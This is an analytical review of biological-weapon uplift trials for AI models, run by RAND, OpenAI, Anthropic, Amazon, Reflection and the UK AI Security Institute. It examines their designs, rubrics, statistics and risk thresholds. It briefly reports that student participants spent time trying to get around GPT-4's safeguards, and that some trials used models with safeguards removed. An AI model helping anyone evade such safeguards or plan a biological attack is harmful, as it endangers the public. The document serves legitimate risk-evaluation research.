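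The third extra team, the "black" team, had extensive experience with language models but no background in biology or operations. RAND added it after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful answers. It used model B and scored 5.24, the highest of the 15. Three teams using the same chatbot on the same scenario scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. That four-point range is about 18 times the average difference between teams with and without a chatbot.

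RAND reviewed the logs and spoke with the black team. It found that the biological part of the team's plan was good because of careful reading of published research, and that the main operational ideas also came from outside the model. This suggests that skill with chatbots was not what made the team dangerous. The score may also be too high, because only four experts judged the plan and they did not hold the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. An equal reduction would have put the black team below the model A team in scenario 2.

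The crimson teams' low scores also do not show that chatbots fail to help people without a biology background. RAND had no crimson or black team that used only the internet, so neither group had a baseline. The crimson teams might have done even worse without a chatbot.

With so few teams, one weak internet team also had a large influence on the averages. In scenario 4, the internet team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. It received the lowest biological rating of the four internet teams, although the judges considered scenario 1 the hardest biologically. Both chatbot teams beat it on viability. Without scenario 4, model A's lead of 0.12 points becomes a deficit of 0.25, and the overall deficit for teams with a chatbot grows from 0.22 to 0.57.

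Because the sample was small, the null result also does not rule out that a chatbot makes plans noticeably better or worse. The 12 published viability scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for a chatbot's average effect, on a scale where the average plan scored about 3.4.

Mouton and colleagues say that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. But 1.0 is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant in their test. If the true effect had been that large, they would have had only about an even chance of detecting it, well below the usual standard of 80%. If the AI had helped only with operations, raising viability by a full point would have required the average operational score to rise by about two points, from 3.06 to 5.0.

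Another reason RAND gives for the low scores is that biological attacks are very hard to plan. It notes that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years, or about 0.02%, involved a biological weapon. This difficulty explains why no team produced a satisfactory plan, but not why the chatbot teams did no better than the others, because even a bad plan can score higher than a worse one on a graded scale.

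Finally, the study tested only planning, and RAND expected execution to be harder. Walsh criticised RAND for announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state actors, when it had measured only the quality of plans. RAND was more careful in the report itself, where it wrote that the results could not disprove a risk and that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Models might have needed only slight improvement to be useful, or they might have remained unable to help for years.

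Later results suggest that the finding soon became outdated. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to Gupta and colleagues' table of earlier studies, but the study had only eight to ten people per group and no significance test.

### After the RAND study

RAND does not appear to have repeated the exercise with newer models. Much of its later work on AI and biology concerns narrower tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) could choose and operate specialised biological tools. The agents managed the initial steps, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish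 between models and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automated grader for step-by-step laboratory instructions, which they describe in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*.

RAND researchers disagree about the risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Examples of guidance cannot establish uplift without a baseline. Brent and McKelvey also want benchmarks based on the structure of the task, with a separate test for each important element of success. Separate tests would address the scoring weakness acknowledged in the 2024 study, but they would not replace studies with human teams.

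Amazon's trial is the closest successor to RAND's exercise. It used larger numbers, partly completed plans and separate ratings for each element, all changes that RAND had suggested. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and another expert joined only when their scores were far apart.

RAND's 45 participants had up to 3,600 hours between them to write 15 plans. Amazon's first and second sessions add up to about 3,900 hours, but spread over 527 people. This gave Amazon's trial the sample size that RAND's lacked, but its participants did not have the weeks that a determined attacker could devote to research. The trial also could not measure how much AI helps people choose a weapon or target, because it gave participants both.

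Gupta and colleagues kept technical and operational ratings separate when they tested for uplift. A gain on any single measure could count as material if it appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Separate ratings showed some differences that a combined score might have obscured. For example, when people revised their work on chemical plans, the model improved the operational ratings but not the technical ones.

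They did combine the two panels' judgements for a separate question, whether plans written with the model were reliable enough to be dangerous. Both panels estimated each plan's chance of causing mass casualties, and the researchers used the lower of the two averages. For biological plans, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%. The lower figure was under the 4% threshold that the researchers had derived from past plots. Taking the geometric mean, as RAND did, would have given about 7%, which is above the threshold, so the outcome depended on how the researchers combined the estimates.

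## A trial with a separate task for each stage

In January 2024, the same month as RAND's red-team study, OpenAI published a trial that scored each stage of the pathway separately. Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage, and 100 people attempted all of them. Participants with GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher than those with only the internet. The gain was not statistically significant on any single task, but the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison OpenAI tested.

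### How the trial worked

Half of the participants were biology experts with a doctorate and professional laboratory experience. The other half, whom OpenAI calls students, had taken at least one university-level biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4, so the two groups had equal numbers of experts and students.

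Participants worked alone, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. They did the tasks in random order, so practice and tiredness did not always affect the same stage. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes, and only two people failed to finish. Everyone attempted every stage, even if they had done badly on another. This avoids the distortion that comes from comparing only the people who reach a late step.

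A Gryphon specialist with a doctorate in virology graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. Each answer was scored from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical detail needed to carry them out), and innovation (whether it offered a new approach). OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found each task.

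### The gated rubric

If a participant missed an early step in a section of the task, OpenAI's graders gave no points for later steps in that section, because the mistake would have stopped any real work from going further. Walsh points out that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

Such a gated rubric can lower scores substantially. Suppose a task has five steps worth two points each, and a person has a 0.6 chance of getting each one right. The average score is 6 out of 10 without gates but 2.8 with them, because only the steps before the first error count.

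Suppose AI raises the chance of success on one step from 0.6 to 0.9. Without gates, the average score rises by 0.6 points whichever step it is. With gates, help on the first step adds 1.4 points, while help on the last step adds less than 0.1. The chance of getting all five steps right rises by half, from 7.8% to 11.7%, whichever step AI helps with.

A gated score reasonably measures how far someone would get before a mistake stopped them, but it can miss help with a late step, even if that step is the bottleneck. OpenAI's stage scores share this weakness with whole-plan scores, because a 10 for accuracy required every step in the stage to be right, and a single early error could remove much of the credit for the rest. OpenAI withheld the rubrics, so outsiders cannot tell how many points the gates removed or from which stages.

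### Results by stage

GPT-4 users scored higher on average for accuracy, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and for completeness, by 0.82 and 0.41 points. After OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, none of the differences was statistically significant. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 did not make people faster or make the tasks seem easier.

OpenAI doubts that the completeness scores reflect a real difference. Language models write at length, whereas people searching the web often leave out details they have found. The same problem could affect the accuracy scores, since a person who knows a step but doesn't write it down gets no credit for it. Longer answers may also have helped graders guess who had used GPT-4.

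On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored as well as experts with only the internet. These stages include scale-up and stabilization, where a single grade for the whole plan could easily hide help from the model. But OpenAI saw this result in the average scores and did not test it for significance, and other features of the trial make it less striking.

Students gained only 0.25 points per task on average, or 1.25 points over the five tasks. If all of that gain came from magnification and formulation, it was about 0.6 points on each. Unless GPT-4 made students clearly worse at another stage, they must have started less than a point behind the experts on those two. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. The pattern may mainly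 show that a doctorate gave people little advantage on magnification and formulation.

The task for each stage also involved a different biological agent and process, so a high score on formulation might reflect an easy choice of agent. OpenAI would have needed to test several agents at each stage to separate the effect of the agent from that of the stage.

OpenAI was also unsure how much the gains mattered. Its staff found that dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information. If so, even a large gain on these written tasks might hardly change anyone's chance of producing a weapon.

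### Different models for experts and students

The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version with its safeguards. Some students spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert conversations. A second check, which used GPT-4 to look for refusals and technical errors, found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts, a smaller gap.

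Experts may have gained more because they ask better questions and spot more mistakes, or their model may have been more helpful. The trial cannot separate these explanations, and the 0.63-point difference between the two groups' gains could also be due to chance. The trial also cannot show what the students would have achieved without refusals, which matters if an attacker can obtain a model without safeguards.

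Use of the model was optional, and some people who had access never sent it a message. Including them keeps the randomised comparison fair and reflects how people behave when a tool is available, but the average gain may then understate how much GPT-4 helped those who used it.

### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI ran 50 one-sided tests, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise. A Bonferroni correction for all 50 would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%.

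OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. The footnote doesn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both, but it probably doesn't apply to the students alone. With 25 people per group, their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if people's average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, which would be very small on a ten-point scale.

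Pooling scores across tasks makes a gain easier to detect because chance errors on different tasks partly cancel out, and because a single test needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose scores on each task had a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.3 with scores on the others. With 25 people per group, a trial would have 80% power to detect a gain of about 2.3 points on a single task after correction for 50 tests, or about 0.95 points on the average of the five tasks, tested once. The experts' gain of 0.88 points is just below the threshold for the average and far below the one for a single task.

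In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 users did slightly better on almost every task, so an average across tasks reflects those gains. RAND's combined score merged biological and operational ratings that moved in different directions, so the changes could cancel out. An average across tasks is not a whole-plan score, however, because it can rise even if people still fail one stage.

*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented the trial as evidence that the model added negligible risk. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in February 2024 that the data should worry people and that OpenAI had analysed it wrongly.

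Marcus mainly objects to OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, which he says is meant to restrain researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. He thinks OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and should have answered it with one uncorrected test on all the accuracy scores. He also notes that a non-significant result from groups of 25 cannot prove that GPT-4 has no effect.

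Marcus is right that one test of total accuracy would have answered the general question better than many tests of single tasks. But a claim that GPT-4 helped with a particular stage still needs a correction, because it comes from searching through several stages. His argument is also weaker if researchers choose the total after seeing the results, since completeness was another plausible main outcome and researchers could have analysed the experts and students together or apart. The larger trial he proposes, with experts and a single test registered in advance, would settle the matter.

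OpenAI had already conceded part of Marcus's case. It disclosed the uncorrected result, warned against relying only on statistical significance, and concluded that the research-only model may improve experts' access to information about biological threats. OpenAI also named its statistical tests in the appendix, though Marcus complains that it did not. It used t-tests, which compare averages, and got the same result from Mann-Whitney tests, which compare ranks.

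### Scores of eight or more

An average gain of 0.88 points could come from people who improved from 2 to 3 or from 7 to 8, and the second would be more worrying. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. In principle only a 10 meant success, but OpenAI also considered scores close to 10 concerning.

On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 except on ideation, which produced a floor effect at those thresholds. When OpenAI counted how many of the five tasks each expert passed at a threshold of 7 or 8, the effect of GPT-4 was moderately large but still not significant.

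Marcus points to formulation, where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. He describes this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. The ratio is correct but is based on only five successes. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time. If the true rates were 4% and 16%, a trial would need 97 experts per group to have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

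Marcus also notes that experts with GPT-4 were ahead on all five tasks at this threshold, and compares this to tossing five tails in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to be more able, it would tend to lead on every task. If scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five by chance about one time in ten. He also singled out the experts after seeing that the students' results were weaker. The pattern is a good reason to run a larger trial, as he recommends, but it is weaker evidence than his calculation implies.

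Marcus also objects that the threshold is arbitrary and discards information. A student's improvement from 7 to 8 counts as a success, but an improvement from 3 to 7 doesn't count at all. No one knows how a score of 8 in a short solo exercise relates to what a group could do with more time and a chance to learn from its mistakes.

### What the trial could not test

Using a different agent for each task limited the information hazard but prevented the trial from testing whether people can join the stages together.

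In a real pathway, choices at one stage limit those at the next. A person might answer every stage well and still have a plan that fails because the answers don't fit together. RAND's scenario 3 contained a related problem, an operation that depended on faulty biology. OpenAI's graders could not have found such an error, because no task built on the answers to earlier ones.

Separate tasks don't measure a chatbot's effect across stages. The chatbot might help someone keep a long plan consistent, which would make the combined uplift larger than the stage scores suggest. Or it might introduce an early error that the person then builds on, which would make the uplift smaller. Multiplying the stage scores together, as *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* does, assumes that neither happens.

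In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues avoided this gap by having each participant plan several parts of one attack. But this meant that participants worked on a connected plan, which OpenAI had designed its tasks to prevent.

### When a missed effect costs more than a false alarm

OpenAI intended the trial as a tripwire, a test that would signal the need for caution and further study. It argued that standard statistical methods suit this purpose poorly because they mainly guard against false positives, whereas false negatives could be much more harmful in tests of model risk.

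This is a strong argument against treating the corrected result as reassuring, but it doesn't show that the effect was real. A tripwire that goes off at every small difference would also soon lose its value. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how large a gain in access to information would be dangerous. Without that figure, researchers can't calculate how many participants they need or decide when a null result is good enough to rule out a dangerous gain.

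Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn OpenAI's point into recommendations. They say researchers should choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it. They also recommend reporting p-values with and without correction, so that a strict correction cannot hide a possible risk.

For null results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Suppose researchers had decided in advance that a gain of one point in average accuracy would be a concern. OpenAI's trial could not have ruled out a gain of that size for experts, because the observed gain was already 0.88 and groups of 25 leave a wide margin of error. Under this approach, OpenAI could have reported that it had not confirmed an effect, but not that GPT-4 was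 safe.

A threshold for concern has to fit the outcome being measured, and their example of a fivefold improvement would not suit OpenAI's scores. On a ten-point scale, an average can rise fivefold only if the internet group averages 2 or less. Even the increase from one to four experts on formulation would fall short, because it is fourfold.

### After the GPT-4 trial

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes another study with Gryphon that covered the same five stages. This time OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, standard GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. Unlike the first trial's design, this one can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards. But OpenAI published the pass rates only as a chart, with little of the detail that had let Marcus and others examine the first trial.

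The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. The trial used a mid-2023 version of the model, without browsing or data-analysis tools. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk category for biology in its own safety framework.

Later evidence also makes it more plausible that AI can raise beginners to expert level on written work. In the 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues, four sets of biology tasks had expert scores for comparison. On some of these, novices with language models outperformed experts who had only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, far more than OpenAI's students had, and used newer models.

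## Developers' trials that grade written plans against a list of steps

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has combined whole-plan and step scoring. Each participant writes one long plan, and graders mark it against a rubric of required steps, recording the points it earned and the number of critical failures it contained. Participants have to make the parts of the plan fit together, which OpenAI's five separate tasks did not require. Graders also credit each correct step, which RAND's judges could not do because they gave one rating for all the biology.

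### The trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic uses "acquisition" more broadly than OpenAI did, to mean the whole route to a weapon and not just the stage of obtaining materials. Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic recruited through two contractors and describes as novices. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model without its safeguards, so refusals did not hinder them as they had hindered some of RAND's teams. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

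The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported the uplift as 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the internet group.

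These results are less precise than they look. Anthropic reported a margin of plus or minus 13 points on the average scores of both the internet and Opus 4 groups, but did not explain the margin alongside the results. If it is a standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, a rough 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4 uplift runs from 1.7 to 3.8, assuming nine people per group. If it is a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, the interval runs from below 1 to about 8, where 1 means no uplift. Anthropic also did not report whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew who had used Claude.

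Anthropic presents the trial as an update to RAND's null result and attributes the change to better models. That explanation is plausible, but removing the safeguards and awarding points for individual steps could also have made a gain easier to find.

### The fivefold threshold

Anthropic concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of at least 5-fold would add significant risk and that 2.8-fold or less would be acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8-fold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out dangerous help and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

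In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noted that the upper threshold, five times the internet group's 25%, is 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

If the maximum score is 100%, the largest possible uplift over a 25% baseline is 4-fold. A 5-fold uplift is possible only if the internet group scores 20% or less. The 2.8-fold threshold can be reached from a 25% baseline, because it corresponds to a score of 70%.

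Anthropic also expressed the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, a term it did not define. If this means the AI group's score minus the internet group's, it would require a score of 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided the difference by the AI group's score:

raw uplift = (AI score − internet score) ÷ AI score = 1 − 1 ÷ (total uplift)

Under this definition, a 5-fold uplift is exactly 0.8, so both versions of the threshold are the same and equally out of reach.

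The system card, published before the criticism, partly explains where the number came from. Anthropic first estimated how much uplift would matter in the real world, where the initial chance of success may be low enough to increase fivefold. It then adopted a similar threshold for written plans and called this conservative, because writing a plan is a much weaker test than attempting it. But scores on written plans have a ceiling, which makes the upper threshold harder to reach and therefore less conservative.

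Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions, because its tests could not rule out the risk. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear thresholds for their individual tests. Anthropic was open to this criticism partly because it had disclosed more than they had.

### Points and fatal errors

A plan can score many points and still be certain to fail. Suppose a rubric has ten steps, each with eight points for practical detail and two for one decision that the step depends on. A wrong decision is a critical failure.

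| Plan | Points for detail (of 80) | Points for decisions (of 20) | Total | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 40 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| AI adds detail | 80 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| AI corrects four decisions | 40 | 18 | 58 | 1 |
| AI corrects all five decisions | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |

In the second row, AI raises the score 1.8-fold but removes no fatal errors. In the last row, it raises the score only 1.2-fold but removes all of them, so that plan is the only one in the table that might work. A threshold based on points would flag the less dangerous kind of help. This could realistically happen because language models readily produce long, detailed text, which is also why OpenAI doubted its completeness scores.

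A simple count of critical failures treats every fatal error as equally serious. But an attacker might discover one mistake at the first attempt and fix it in an afternoon, while another might take an expert months to find.

An average count of critical failures can also hide the plans that matter most. An average of four could mean that every plan has four, or that half have eight and half have none. A single plan out of ten with no critical failures would be more worrying than a small improvement in the other nine. Researchers therefore need to publish the number of plans with no critical failures, along with the average score and the average number of critical failures.

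### Later trials in the series

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a 1.97-fold uplift in a trial where people with doctorate-level training wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for one difficult virus. Opus 4's uplift was 1.82-fold in this kind of trial, but 2.53-fold in an earlier kind, where a different group planned the whole route to a weapon. The 2.53-fold and 1.97-fold figures are therefore not directly comparable.

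| Task and participants | Model | Average score with AI | Uplift over internet only | Average critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan, novices | Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | Chart only |
| Acquisition plan, novices | Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | Chart only |
| Virus protocol, doctorate level | Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 1.32 | 9.6 of 18 |
| Virus protocol, doctorate level | Opus 4 | 50% | 1.82 | 8.4 of 18 |
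| Virus protocol, doctorate level | Opus 4.5 | 67% | 1.97 | 5.8 of 18 |
| Virus protocol, doctorate level | Mythos Preview | Chart only | Not stated | 4.3 of 18 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important signal of growing capability: an uplift of more than 2-fold, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. The uplift narrowly missed the first threshold. The reported ratio implies that the internet group averaged about 34%, so the AI group would have passed the threshold if its own average had been one percentage point higher. Because only ten people used the model, one of them could have raised the average that much by scoring ten points higher.

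Participants also had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time helped the internet group too, raising its average score from about 27% to 34%. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the internet group from its own trial. Comparing Opus 4.5 with the earlier internet group would have given an uplift of about 2.4-fold, but part of that would have come from the extra time.

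Even with the right comparison, the ratio hides some of the change. The AI group's lead over the internet group grew by nearly half, from about 22 percentage points with Opus 4 to 33 with Opus 4.5, but the ratio rose by only 8% because the internet group's score had risen too.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, with the same kind of task. In its system card, Anthropic describes a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each for an error that would by itself make the procedure fail. Twelve people used the model, six used only the internet, and everyone had 16 hours to work. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group. It averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had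 two critical failures.

Working as an agent without a human participant, the model produced five protocols that averaged 4.0 critical failures. They scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols that people wrote with its help. The participants were trained in biology, but they do not seem to have added much to what the model could do alone.

The series does not show steady improvement, since people using Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5. However, the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, the difference may be due to chance. The Opus 4.5 average is 5.8 in that model's system card but 5.6 in the Mythos Preview system card.

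The threshold also changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average had been below 1.8 critical failures. The actual average of 4.3 was far above that, but it was below the threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5. Someone who compared only the verdicts in the two system cards would miss the change in threshold.

Anthropic had warned that it might revise the earlier threshold, and the stricter one is easier to justify. If the 18 gates were equally difficult and independent, about 0.6% of protocols would have no critical failures when the average was 4.5, and about 15% would have none when it was 1.8. Real gates vary in difficulty and are not independent, but the comparison shows why even a large fall in the average may leave almost every protocol unworkable.

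The Mythos Preview card also describes a trial in which plans were judged as a whole. Ten biologists with doctorate-level training used the model to develop plans for a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts rated how much the model had helped and how likely each plan was to succeed. No plan was rated highly on both. Anthropic describes no internet-only group, so the ratings are expert opinions about uplift rather than measurements of it.

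### Expert red-teaming

Anthropic also asks specialists to question its models directly. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing how much Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could help with difficult problems in weapons development. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the pathway, but that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding.

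These findings are compatible, because a model can make some steps much easier while giving advice on another that ruins the attempt. But the experts referred to many actors, not all of them. Someone trained well enough to notice the critical errors might keep the useful advice and discard the rest, so these errors offer less protection against a skilled attacker than against a novice.

Unlike a single uplift figure, red-teaming can show where a model helps. It is weaker evidence of how much the model helps, because it has no comparison group. Deloitte also graded the acquisition trial, so the two sets of findings for Opus 4 are not fully independent.

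For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate uplift and feasibility on numerical scales. The uplift scale ran from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The feasibility scale ran from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a credible plan that a motivated expert could carry out without major changes).

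The median uplift rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Most experts could work with the model towards a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still required substantial outside expertise.

Several of them observed that the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about. If that is true, novices should gain more than specialists. But one expert cautioned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field, which would only make the model seem more helpful. A trial that grades the finished work can distinguish between these explanations, because an impressive but wrong answer earns no points.

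### When the baseline is another model

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that measured uplift against another AI model rather than against the internet alone. The company Reflection ran the trial before releasing Beam, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run). Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. All 20 came from outside science and engineering and had at most an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known virus, using only the model they had been given.

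This comparison has one advantage over most uplift trials. Reflection gave the models aliases, so participants did not know which one they were using.

The firm Nemesys Insights, which had also worked on Amazon's trial, built the rubric with outside specialists. It contained 14 indicators, each marked pass or fail and weighted by importance. The indicators made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far a plan successfully progressed through the sequence of stages. The specialists left out several key indicators to keep the rubric itself from being dangerous, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a plan was complete.

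The 20% for progress penalises an early mistake only slightly. Suppose the 14 indicators had equal weights and the progress score counted only those passed before the first failure. A plan that failed the first indicator and passed the other 13 would score 74 out of 100. One that passed the first ten and failed the rest would score 71, although it would get much further in practice.

Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users averaged 0.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

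This is a clear floor effect. If the true share of people scoring above zero were 20% with Kimi K3 and 10% with Beam, researchers would need about 200 people per group, rather than the trial's ten, to have 80% power to detect the difference.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores support part of this claim, since participants using Beam averaged 0.4, so the model cannot have raised their average by more than 0.4 points. But this result applies to people with no scientific background who had five hours, and the conclusion is less secure for Kimi K3. One person in ten scored 56 with Kimi K3, and without an internet-only group it is unclear how much of that score came from the model. If many people tried, occasional high scores would matter more than a median of zero.

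Reflection designed the trial to answer a narrower question, whether releasing Beam would add to an existing risk. This is a reasonable question for a developer of open-weight models, because if attackers can already download an equally helpful model, another one may give them little that is new. The answer does not show how dangerous either model is.

The relation between the two kinds of uplift is a simple product:

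uplift over the internet = (new model ÷ rival model) × (rival model ÷ internet)

If people score three times as high with either the rival model or the new model as with the internet alone, the new model's uplift is 1 over the rival and 3 over the internet. A report that gives only the first figure would make a powerful model look harmless.

Anthropic's protocol trials illustrate the "boiling frog" problem, in which using each model as the baseline for the next can hide the total increase. The average score with Opus 4 was 1.24 times the average with Sonnet 3.7, and the average with Opus 4.5 was 1.34 times the average with Opus 4. The combined increase is 1.66-fold, though some of it reflects the longer time in the last trial.

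In principle, Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring risk against what people could do with 2023 tools. But its control groups use the internet as it is at the time of the trial, which increasingly includes AI-generated answers.

Developers can also decide whether to run a human trial by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 5, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, because it judged that the model was no more capable than its earlier Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on those tests.

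Anthropic nevertheless considered Opus 5 the weaker model, partly because of a small experiment in which the models had to complete a harmless 24-hour protein-design project on their own and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one run. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in its first run and none in its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to establish a reliable difference, but they illustrate how strong results on separate tasks can overstate how well a model will complete a whole project.

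### Which developers publish scores by step

Few developers publish recent human trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. It seems to cover only the models of that time, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before and Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

OpenAI published results by stage for both of its trials, and Amazon separated technical from operational ratings. Anthropic publishes total scores and the number of critical failures, but not which steps participants got right or which gates they failed. Reflection shows each participant's total score without a breakdown by indicator.

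The missing breakdown matters because the same average can describe different situations. Suppose people using a model make four critical failures on average. If nearly everyone fails the same four gates, those are probably the bottlenecks, and a future model that helped with them could change the outcome abruptly. If different people fail different gates, a team might avoid most of the errors with the current model by combining its members' knowledge.

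Anthropic does publish some information of this kind for automated tests. Opus 4 performed two long virology tasks without a human participant and had to get every part right. Anthropic reported that the improvement over earlier models came mainly from design work on a computer, and much less from laboratory protocols.

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, because a list of the gates that people fail most often could show an attacker where to seek expert help. Anthropic keeps some results and thresholds private for such reasons and shares its full assessment with outside partners who test its models. But Ho and Berg doubt that safety explains every omission, since publishing the range of possible scores would reveal nothing dangerous.

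A developer could also publish pass rates for numbered gates without naming them. Readers would then know whether almost everyone failed a few of the gates, and whether AI helped with those or only with the easy ones. They would still have to trust the developer's choice of gates, and with groups of about ten people, the pass rate for any one gate would be very uncertain.

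## Tests of single skills by government institutes and research groups

Government institutes and research groups usually test one skill at a time, such as writing a laboratory procedure or working out why an experiment failed. Many of their tests involve no human participants. In these tests, researchers give the task to a model and compare its score with that of experts, so the result does not measure uplift.

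### How AISI grades a written procedure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers human uplift trials the best measure of how helpful a model is, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) describes a cheaper substitute. A model receives a broad scientific goal and must write step-by-step instructions for reaching it. A good answer is about ten times as long as an answer to an ordinary test question and would take an expert several hours to write. A second model grades each answer against a rubric that specialists prepared.

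The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The grading model works upwards and stops at the first requirement that the answer fails. A score below 5 means the answer lacks something essential and would not work as written. AISI calls answers that score 5 or more "feasible". The grading model marks each answer ten times, and AISI reports the median.

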